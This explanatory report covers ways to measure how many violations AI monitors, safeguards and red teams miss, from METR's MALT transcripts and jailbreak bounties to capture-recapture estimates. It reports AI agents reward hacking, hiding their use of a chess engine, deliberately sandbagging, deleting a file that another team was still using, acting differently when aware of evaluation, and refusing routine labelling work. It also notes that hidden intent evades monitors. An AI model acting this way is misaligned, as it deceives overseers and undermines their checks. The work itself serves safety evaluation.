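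The rule must also be clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told it was being evaluated on "your ability" at chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, which was counted as cheating. When Hoang added a definition saying that the model's own ability meant relying on its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but the contrast is too large to be chance. The model may have understood "your ability" to include the tools it was given. If so, the original 20 out of 20 measured the ambiguity of the rule. The model also did not disclose in its final answers that it had used the engine, which is harder to excuse.

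### Transcripts labelled by people

An evaluator can also collect violations that have already happened and have people label them. In October 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released one such collection, called MALT. METR (2025) had begun using AI monitors to check its evaluations but lacked data to show whether the monitors worked. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed some behaviour of interest.

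METR estimates that about 6% of the transcripts it presumed benign but did not review are wrongly labelled. That would be nearly 500 of the 8,229 transcripts, several times the 103 natural examples of reward hacking in the whole collection. METR therefore tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

The monitors score each transcript for suspicion. METR chose a threshold at which 5% of benign transcripts raise a false alarm, about as many as its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance or sabotage. The 87% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way because there were only about a hundred examples of reward hacking.

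A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts when given METR's prompt, so a company that deployed either model with that prompt would, in effect, have had no monitor. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

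#### What the sandbagging figure measures

The reward hacking in MALT happened naturally, but METR produced most of the sandbagging by instructing a model to do it. METR had searched its existing transcripts and found no natural examples of the most serious kinds, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage tasks without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, so METR had another model edit out those mentions. The edits made it seem that the agent had chosen sabotage on its own.

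METR warns that the instructed examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking but made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, whereas deliberate failure can look exactly like honest failure unless the agent writes down its intention. The 80% recall therefore applies to agents that follow an instruction to sabotage and often say so in their reasoning. An agent that also concealed its aim in its reasoning might be much harder to catch. METR thinks that some sandbagging can't be detected from a single transcript.

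The natural examples have a different weakness. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification by AI models. People then reviewed every example, which removed false alarms but could not add cheating that the search had missed. If the search favoured cases that AI models easily recognise, the collection will overstate the performance of any monitor based on a similar model. METR also noticed that its monitors missed a few obvious cases that it had found by other means.

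#### From the test to a million sessions

A false-alarm rate of 5% would overwhelm the company in the running example. If its traffic contains 800 violations and a monitor with that rate catches 80% of them, the monitor catches 640 violations and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its flags are correct. The company's actual monitor flags only 500 sessions. A monitor like those in MALT would need a much stricter threshold to flag so few, which would lower its recall by an amount that can't be determined from the published 5% figures.

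Hall and Thompson draw a similar distinction. They consider the models they tested unsuitable where someone must catch nearly every violation, because there are too many false alarms, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average. To make that estimate, an analyst can use labelled cases to correct for false alarms and missed violations, without anyone investigating each flag.

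### How Gray Swan's cheating rates were established

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

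The denominator is sound, since Gray Swan chose the runs in advance and divides by all of them. The numerator depends on how Gray Swan decided which runs were cheats, which the tracker's overview does not explain. Faisal describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Software could establish the deletion exactly by checking whether the file still exists. Deciding whether an agent has undermined the purpose of its task often takes judgement, and a person or an AI model reading the transcript can miss things.

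If a judge misses the same share of every model's cheating, all the rates are too low but the ranking is correct. If some models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, the ranking may be wrong too. A judge that recognised only one in five of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheats would report a rate of 0.8% when the true rate was 4%, and 4% is about the published figure for Fable 5.2. No plausible error of this kind would close the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and either Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

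Chance also matters for the models with low scores. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders means little. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Where planted cases mislead

Most mistakes with planted cases make a detector look better than it is, and the most common is probably planting violations that are easier to catch than real ones. In Zhong and colleagues' results, the Sonnet 4 monitor's recall fell by about half between short problems and realistic software projects. A company that tested it only on short problems would have expected it to miss about one cheat in eight. But if the company plants only its most ingenious examples, the monitor may do better on real traffic than in the test.

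The real violations a company knows about are mostly the ones its monitor caught, so copying them is a weaker remedy than it seems. Suppose the agents commit two types of violation equally often, and the monitor catches 95% of type A and 5% of type B. The company plants 100 copies of its confirmed catches, in proportion to how often it has caught each type.

| | Real violations | Real violations caught | Planted copies | Planted copies caught |
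|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 400 | 380 | 95 | 90 |
| Type B | 400 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 400 (50%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |

The monitor scores 90% recall on the test even though it catches half of all violations. The company kept the answers secret and counted correctly, but it based the planted violations on ones the monitor had flagged, so the denominator still depended on the monitor. Violations found by random sampling or reported by customers are better to copy because the monitor did not select them.

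A random sample can also test the result. If the monitor misses only 44 violations in 999,500 unflagged sessions, a random 3,000 of those sessions will usually contain none and contain two or more less than 1% of the time. Finding two would be strong evidence that the monitor catches a smaller share of real violations than of planted ones.

#### Leaked answers and repeated tests

A held-out oracle stops working when its answers leak. In one version of this, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls *solution contamination*, an agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have. Human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but the agency warns that its search may have missed others.

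Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, suggests that such searches can miss many violations. He individually audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, often because the model had found a published solution online. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, Cybench. Because the 37.1% is a share of successful runs only, the comparable figure is the share of all runs, which is about 15% (the average pass rate of 41.5% minus the honest pass rate of 26.1%). This is still about 50 times NIST's figure, but the models and test conditions also differed, so missed violations may not explain the whole gap.

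Answers can leak to detectors too. METR published 7,179 of its transcripts, with labels, a year before Hall and Thompson's retest, and withheld the rest partly to keep some test data unseen. Newer models may have been trained on the published transcripts, which could explain part of their improvement at detecting reward hacking. Their recall for sandbagging hardly changed, however, which is some evidence against this explanation, because memorising the labels should have raised it as well.

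Developers can fit a monitor to a test without ever seeing the answers if they run the test too often. Suppose they try 20 versions of a monitor on the same 50 planted violations and keep the best. If every version has a true recall of 90% and their errors are independent, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will catch 48 or more, for an apparent recall of at least 96%. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the version on one set of cases and measuring its recall once on another.

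#### Recognised tests and missing types

Sometimes an agent or a monitor can tell that a case is artificial. MALT includes natural transcripts in which the agent showed awareness that it was being evaluated. An agent that behaves better under evaluation will have a lower cheating rate in a test like Gray Swan's than in ordinary use. Planted violations may also share some feature that real ones lack, which a monitor could use to detect them. METR removed the mentions of its instructions because a monitor could otherwise have caught the sabotage by noticing that someone had asked for it. METR ran the same editing procedure on all its transcripts, including the benign ones, so that traces of the editing would not reveal which ones contained sabotage.

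The hardest omission to correct is a type of violation that nobody thought to plant. If 70% of real violations belong to types in the test, and the monitor catches 90% of those, it catches 63% of all violations plus an unknown share of the other 30%. Overall recall could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, and planting more violations of the same types would not narrow that range. In practice the 70% is also unknown, because calculating it requires knowing about the missing types. Random sampling can reveal these types if they are common enough. Attackers who adapt to the monitor make the problem worse, because they have a reason to look for violations its developers did not foresee.

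## Independent red teams

Planted cases stay the same even after the detector has learned to catch them. A *red team* is a group of people or systems assigned to produce violations that the detector may miss. When the detector catches an attempt, the team can change it and try again. Because the detector's maker no longer chooses the cases, they are more likely to include kinds of violations the maker never considered.

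A red team's independence depends on who chooses the attempts, logs them, judges which ones succeeded, and decides what to publish. A developer that keeps any of these jobs can affect the result, even without meaning to. If it chooses the attempts, the test has the same blind spots as one that uses planted attempts. If it keeps the only log, nobody else can check how many attempts there were. If it judges success, it can rule that a harmful result was harmless or out of scope. And if it controls publication, it can hire five red teams and release only the report of the one that found nothing, which would mislead readers about the detector even if it described that team's work accurately.

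### When the detector judges the attempts

Suppose a company hires a red team to test a classifier that blocks harmful answers from a chatbot. The team makes 1,000 attempts, and in 300 of them the chatbot writes something harmful. The classifier blocks 240 of these answers and misses 60, so the team has succeeded 60 times. If the company uses the same classifier to look for harmful answers among those that got through, the classifier will miss all 60 again, and the company will report no successes in 1,000 attempts. It would have reported the same if the classifier had missed all 300. Using a newer version of the classifier to check the answers helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

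Companies use software as the judge because there is so much to read. garak's *Understanding detectors* explains that a scan with the tool often produces tens of thousands of answers. Programs called detectors then flag answers as failures, some by looking for keywords and others with a trained classifier. The language model is under test here, so the detectors serve as the oracle. According to garak's *Reporting*, the tool's hit log lists only the attempts scored as successful. A user who reads only this log can find false alarms, but would have to sample the other answers to find successful attacks that a detector missed.

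garak's developers also measure the judges. They publish precision, recall and the combined F1 score for individual detectors, with a confidence interval for F1 if there are at least 50 labelled answers. If a detector finds only 60% of real failures, a user can see that the success rate in a scan may be too low. The garak documentation is open about the gaps in this disclosure. Language models supplied some of the labels, and some detectors have no scores, so they don't appear in the rankings. A detector that searches for a fixed marker will miss any successful attack whose answer lacks it.

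### Covert tests at US airports

In 2015, auditors working for the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security tested airport checkpoints run or overseen by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is part of the department. ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, screeners patted down an undercover tester after he set off an alarm but missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

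If the report is right, the checkpoints caught three attempts in 70, or about 4%. No official source confirms these numbers. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), gives no results because the number of tests and their outcomes are secret. Roth (2015), then the inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports. Neffenger, who ran TSA at the time, told senators that the failure rate had greatly disturbed him. These statements fit a very high failure rate but don't establish 67 out of 70.

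Roth also testified that the auditors had no special knowledge or training. This makes the result more worrying, because a well-prepared attacker would presumably do at least as well.

TSA's best-known public figure is the number of firearms it finds. The count was 2,653 in 2015, according to Federal News Network's *TSA finds 20 percent more firearms in carry-on bags* (2016). TSA (2025) gives 6,737 for 2023 and 6,678 for 2024. Nobody knows how many firearms got through, so the rise since 2015 could reflect better screening, more guns or both. Wood (2025), in *TSA Discovers Stunning Number of Firearms in 2024*, reports the 2024 total as 7.4 firearms per million travellers. This is the number of firearms found divided by the number of passengers, whereas a detection rate would divide it by the number of firearms passengers brought.

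The audit's detection rate is probably too low for the firearms in TSA's count. The auditors hid their items deliberately, and the audit concentrated on body scanners, which detect objects under clothing. The firearms TSA counted were in bags, and a pistol that a traveller has forgotten in a backpack is probably much easier to find. If checkpoints caught about 4% of weapons, the 2,653 catches in 2015 would imply about 62,000 firearms, but the true number could be far lower.

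The auditors worked for an office separate from TSA and ran the tests themselves, but TSA decides which results are classified. Roth considered the secrecy justified. His office gave the full report, including the failure rate, to the department and the congressional committees that oversee TSA, but the public did not see the rate.

### Anthropic's bug bounty and public challenge

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants looked for a *universal* jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

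Anthropic invited 405 people and estimates that 183 took an active part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a detector that blocks so much will miss fewer attacks.

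The classifiers missed some harmful answers even though no participant reported a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail. The easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. The classifiers missed dozens of violations if any harmful answer at half detail counts as one, but none that participants reported if a violation requires ten such answers from one jailbreak.

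Participants chose the attempts, but Anthropic set the questions, kept the logs, supplied the judge and published the results. The judge was a language model that compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. It was separate from the classifiers, so they did not determine which of their own misses were counted. However, Sharma and colleagues found that participants had mostly learned to pass the judge's grading without obtaining equally useful information, so some of the counted successes may be spurious.

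One report did appear to answer all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) reach the user after a classifier had triggered, and did not count it. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone. In a test of the whole system, the attack succeeded, and the airport auditors, who counted failures of equipment, procedure and staff alike, would presumably have counted it.

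Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, reports on a public challenge in February 2025. It had eight questions on chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic paid prizes to all four, but ruled that one had found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline case, and the other two did not meet the contest's definition. The number of universal jailbreaks is therefore one, two or four, depending on how strictly one reads the rules.

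The participant total of 339 apparently leaves out everyone who tried the first question and failed, because a chart in the post shows that 339 users passed that question. If so, four out of 339 is the success rate among people who had already passed the first question.

#### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems using further bounties. It counts a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

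| System | Attempts counted | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The last row represents about 1,736 hours of work. The rates suggest steady progress, but they are based on very few successes. If the production version were no better than the previous generation, and attempts were independent, the 14 vulnerabilities in those two rows would still split at least this favourably about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems by raising the maximum reward, replacing four of the eight questions, and giving participants sample questions with marking schemes.

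The column of attempts has a mild form of the circular denominator. To exclude people who had joined for other purposes, Anthropic counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The total would therefore omit attackers skilled enough to be refused only rarely. A classifier that refused many harmless questions would add ordinary users' queries to the total and make vulnerabilities look rarer. The first bounty used a similar rule to count its 183 "active" participants, who had to have made at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

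### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. If every system eventually fails, the time to failure is more informative than the failure itself. For biological misuse, AISI's experts took 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a rise from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. These times depend on the experts' skill and tools as well as the safeguards, and better tools could shorten them again.

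Outside tests can still depend on the developer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query in the test, but OpenAI had supplied those queries. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The published failure therefore concerns an earlier version, and the test doesn't show whether the update fixed it.

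### Why success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, which readers use to rank systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these rankings compare different quantities. The rate is usually the share of *goals* that attackers achieved, such as getting a forbidden question answered, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

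One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The older attack was scored on one answer per question, whereas the new one was scored on the best of 392. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. When they gave requests with no special attack 50 tries each on one model, 83% succeeded. In another study, the best attack had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries.

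The questions can differ too. That second study used 160 supposedly harmful questions, and the models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. Answers to the two acceptable questions still raise the attack success rate, even though they violate nothing.

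A judge's error rates can also differ between systems. In an example from the paper, the true attack success rate is 50% for both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For system A, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. System B looks less safe only because of the judge's errors. Analysts can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates for each system, but jailbreaking studies rarely report them.

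Tests of monitors raise a similar problem. In November 2026, AISI published a case study showing that the choice of attacks can make these tests misleading. At a U.S. House hearing in 2015, a speaker recalled leaked figures from 2007 in which airport screeners had failed 75% of the time. The reported 67 failures in 70 tests is a rate of 96%, but this doesn't show that screening got worse unless we know how the two sets of tests differed.

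A fairer comparison tests every model under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for four models and reports how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

### What a red-team result can support

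One confirmed success refutes the claim that a detector catches everything, no matter who the attackers were or how many attempts they made.

A success rate supports much less, partly because it depends on what the red team does after it succeeds. Suppose a team tests the monitor from the million-session example, and its first 199 attempts fail but the next one works. If the team stops there, its success rate is 0.5%. If it repeats the successful attempt another 800 times and the monitor misses it every time, the rate is 801 in 1,000, or about 80%, even though the monitor has the same weakness in both cases.

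Subtracting a red team's success rate from 100% does not give a monitor's recall in deployment, because the red team's mix of violations may differ from the mix in real traffic. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of careless violations and 30% of carefully hidden ones. If nine in ten of the red team's violations are carefully hidden, the monitor catches 36% of them. If nine in ten violations in real traffic are careless, its recall there is 84%. Reporting 36% would understate recall on present traffic, though it might be about right if agents later learned to hide their violations.

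When a red team finds nothing, the rule of three can limit the estimated success rate only if the attempts are a random sample of the cases that the claim covers. Participants in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage version found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, which would put the success rate below about one in 190,000. But these attempts were whatever the participants thought to try, not a random sample. The zero was accurate for them but did not hold for expert red-teamers outside the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that these experts found universal jailbreaks in the same version, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

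Red teams also got different results on GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. GPT-5.6 Sol held in FAR.AI's test. The two teams may have faced different safeguards, because OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected that more testing would uncover similar ones. A result of "held" is best read together with the red team's budget and skills, and it is still useful to a company whose likely attackers have no more of either.

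### The case for internal red teams

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. Their staff know how the system works, can test versions that outsiders have never seen, and can start a new round as soon as a repair is ready. They can also keep a working attack secret until the company has fixed the weakness. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of use of one AI chip) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep attacking the model during deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Such reruns show whether old repairs still work, although they again rely on a fixed test set.

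Outside teams can have much of the access that internal teams have if the developer allows it. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An outside team can preserve secrecy by publishing the outcome and giving the method only to the developer. Internal teams are faster, which matters most for finding and repairing flaws. Speed matters less for checking a claim about a finished system, because that takes one well-timed test.

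Internal searches also miss vulnerabilities that others can find. AISI reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. It makes sense for the internal team to search continuously and for an outside team to test the claims the company makes to others.

The developer can still refuse access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September 2026 that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the results in December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But it disabled the cyber safeguards for those tests, so they measured what the models can do in an attack but not how often the safeguards would have stopped them.

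## Estimating missed violations from the overlap of two detectors

Random samples and red teams take a lot of human effort. A company that has a second detector can also run it on the same traffic and compare the violations each detector catches. If the first detector caught nearly everything the second one finds, its list is probably close to complete. Many more violations are probably missing from both lists if most of the second detector's finds are new. *Capture-recapture* uses this comparison to estimate the total number of violations. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then catching a second batch and checking how many have marks.

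### The calculation

In the million sessions, reviewers confirmed 400 of the monitor's flags as violations. Suppose the company runs a second detector on the same sessions, and reviewers confirm 300 violations among its flags. Of these, 240 are also among the monitor's 400.

The monitor therefore caught 240 of the 300 violations on the second list, or 80%. If that list is a fair cross-section of all violations, the monitor caught about 80% of those too, and 400 is 80% of 500. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the two lists, *m* for the number of violations on both and *N* for the unknown total,

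$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 300}{240} = 500$$

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*. The two lists contain 460 different violations (400 + 300 − 240), so both detectors missed about 40 of the estimated 500. By the same reasoning, the second detector's estimated recall is 240/400, or 60%. Reviewers have read only sessions that at least one detector flagged.

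The formula is the same as in fault seeding, except that the violations the monitor caught take the place of the planted bugs. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this substitution to Basin, who in 1973 had two testers search the same program and treated the bugs the first tester found as if they had been planted.

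The estimate is erratic when the overlap is small. Suppose two detectors find ten and eight violations. With two in common the estimated total is 40, with one it is 80, and with none the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this and is less biased for short lists:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1$$

It gives 32, 48.5 and 98 in the three cases. For the company's longer lists it gives 499.8, almost the same as the simple formula. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the estimator's variance, which here implies a 95% interval of about 482 to 518 violations. The monitor's recall would then be between 77% and 83%. This interval accounts only for chance. If the method's assumptions fail, the estimate can shift much further.

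### What the estimate assumes

Both detectors must have had the same violations to find, which statisticians call a *closed population*. Suppose 500 violations happen every month, and the second list covers a month that began two weeks after the first list's. The lists would still contain 400 and 300 violations, but they would share only about 120, all from the two weeks that both lists cover. The estimate would be 1,000, although only 750 violations happened over the six weeks.

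Reviewers must also recognise when the same violation is on both lists. This is easy if a whole session counts as one violation, but harder if the detectors flag single actions and describe them differently. If reviewers fail to match 24 of the 240 shared violations, the overlap drops to 216 and the estimate rises to 556. Treating two different violations as one lowers the estimate. Gosky's *Bayesian Analysis and Matching Errors in Closed Population Capture Recapture Models* describes this problem in surveys that identify animals by DNA from their hair. Close relatives can look like the same animal, which makes the population seem smaller than it is.

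False alarms on either list also distort the result. The monitor raised 500 flags, 100 of them false. Suppose the second detector raised 400, also with 100 false alarms, and the company uses the raw flags without reviewing them. If the detectors have no false alarms in common, the estimate is 500 × 400/240, or 833. If both falsely flag the same 100 sessions, the overlap is 340 and the estimate is 588.

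A company can check these conditions from its own records, at least roughly, but the remaining two are much harder to check. *Equal catchability* means a detector is as likely to catch one violation as any other. *Independence* means the second detector is as likely to catch a violation the monitor missed as one the monitor caught. If some violations are hard for both detectors, the lists are dependent even though neither detector influences the other.

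### When both detectors catch the easy cases

Suppose there were really 1,000 violations. Half are easy to recognise, and the other half are so well hidden that neither detector catches any.

| | Violations | Monitor catches | Second detector catches | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 300 | 240 |
| Hard | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 240 |

The company's records are the same as before, so the estimate is still 500 violations and 80% recall. True recall is 40%. The estimate is correct for the easy violations but omits the hard ones.

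It is possible to write the dependence into the formula. Let *d* be the actual overlap divided by the overlap that independent detectors with the same numbers of catches would have by chance. Then

$$N = d \times \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Of 1,000 violations, the monitor catches 40% and the second detector catches 30%. If the detectors were independent, both would catch the same 12%, or 120 violations. They actually share 240, so *d* is 2. The company cannot calculate *d* from the two lists alone because the calculation requires the true total, so it can only try different values of *d*.

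| *d* | Total violations | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 460 | 87% |
| 1 | 500 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 750 | 53% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20% |

The top row is a limit regardless of how dependent the two detectors are, because reviewers have confirmed 460 different violations. As with user reports, the known misses cap the monitor's recall, here at 400/460, but the two lists set no lower limit on it. Collecting more data only narrows the interval around 500 and doesn't move it towards 1,000.

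The estimate is instead too high when the detectors tend to catch *different* violations. Briand and colleagues note that software inspectors who specialise in different kinds of defect will have fewer finds in common, while those who collaborate will have more. Suppose there are 500 violations and the company designed the second detector to look for what the monitor misses. The detectors again catch 400 and 300 but share only 200, so between them they have found all 500. The estimate is 600, and the monitor's recall appears to be 67% when it is 80%. In a more extreme case, the monitor stops a session as soon as it detects a violation and the second detector receives only the sessions that continue, so the two lists have nothing in common, however good the detectors are.

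Both kinds of dependence can be present at once. Two detectors may specialise in different kinds of violation and also both tend to miss another kind, so the estimate could be too high, too low or correct by chance.

### What a third list can repair

With a third detector, the company can compare three pairs of lists instead of one. Suppose again that there are 1,000 violations, half easy and half hard, and that the third detector catches 300 of them. The table shows the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from each pair, for two possible third detectors.

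| What the third detector catches | Monitor and second | Monitor and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all violations, easy or hard | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% of the easy ones, none of the hard ones | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the first row the estimates disagree, which warns the company that at least two of its detectors are dependent. Statisticians handle this with a *log-linear model*. Every violation that someone has found has one of seven patterns, such as "on the first and third lists but not the second". The number with the eighth pattern, on none of the lists, is unknown. Let *x*₁ be 1 for patterns that include the first list and 0 for the others, and likewise for *x*₂ and *x*₃. The model is

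$$\log(\text{expected count}) = u + u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + u_3x_3 + u_{12}x_1x_2 + u_{13}x_1x_3 + u_{23}x_2x_3$$

The terms with one subscript reflect how much each detector catches, and those with two subscripts measure the dependence within each pair. An analyst can solve for all seven terms using the seven known counts. For the violations on no list, every *x* is zero, so the remaining term, *u*, is the logarithm of the missing number. Two lists give only three counts, which are enough to solve for *u*, *u*₁ and *u*₂ but not for a term measuring dependence.

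In the first row of the table, the three lists contain 622 different violations, and the model estimates that another 378 are on no list, for the correct total of 1,000. In the second row, all the pairs agree, so the model finds no dependence and estimates a total of 500. The model has no term for dependence among all three lists, because only the missing eighth count, the number of violations on no list, could reveal it. More lists would not help if their detectors also missed every hard violation.

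With real lists, the analyst must also choose which pair terms to include. Wesson et al. (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection*, simulated five patterns of dependence among three lists. Choosing the model by a standard criterion gave accurate totals for some patterns but not all, and they warn that the wrong model can produce implausible totals.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many deadly incidents are missing from a database of 1,562 that occurred between 2014 and 2025. It sorts the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Because newspapers often repeat official press releases, its model allows for dependence between the lists. The model also allows for incidents of different sizes. The paper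 estimates that between 2,170 and 2,952 incidents took place, so the database contains 53–72% of them. The database contains a larger share of the deaths, 62–81%, because small incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded.

All four lists came from the same database. If its staff learned of an incident from a UN agency and didn't also record a newspaper report of it, the media list would wrongly omit it. Zens and Sigman acknowledge this limitation. A company would face the same problem if it built its "second list" from whatever its incident team happened to write down.

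### The record in software inspection

Biologists have tested capture-recapture extensively in simulations. Eick and colleagues introduced it in 1992 to software inspection, where several people read the same document and list its defects. They did not know the true number of defects in their documents, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak support because they had little basis for judging how many defects they had all missed.

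Briand and colleagues used requirements documents whose number of defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA had each read the documents on their own in two earlier experiments. The eight documents, counting revised versions separately, had between 15 and 29 known defects each. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more people who had read the same document, and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

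The estimates were usually too low. For teams of two, the method corresponding to Lincoln-Petersen had a median error of −45%, so a document with 29 defects would appear to have about 16. For teams of three, the median error was −34%. Briand and colleagues considered a typical error above 20% too large to be practical, and they also rejected methods that sometimes gave totals that were far too high. By these standards, no method was good enough with fewer than four inspectors.

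With four or more inspectors, they recommend the *jackknife*, a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It takes the number of different defects found and adds an estimate of those missed, based on how many defects only one or a few inspectors noticed. The improvement came mainly from allowing for differences between defects. Also allowing for differences between inspectors added little, though the inspectors were all experienced professionals.

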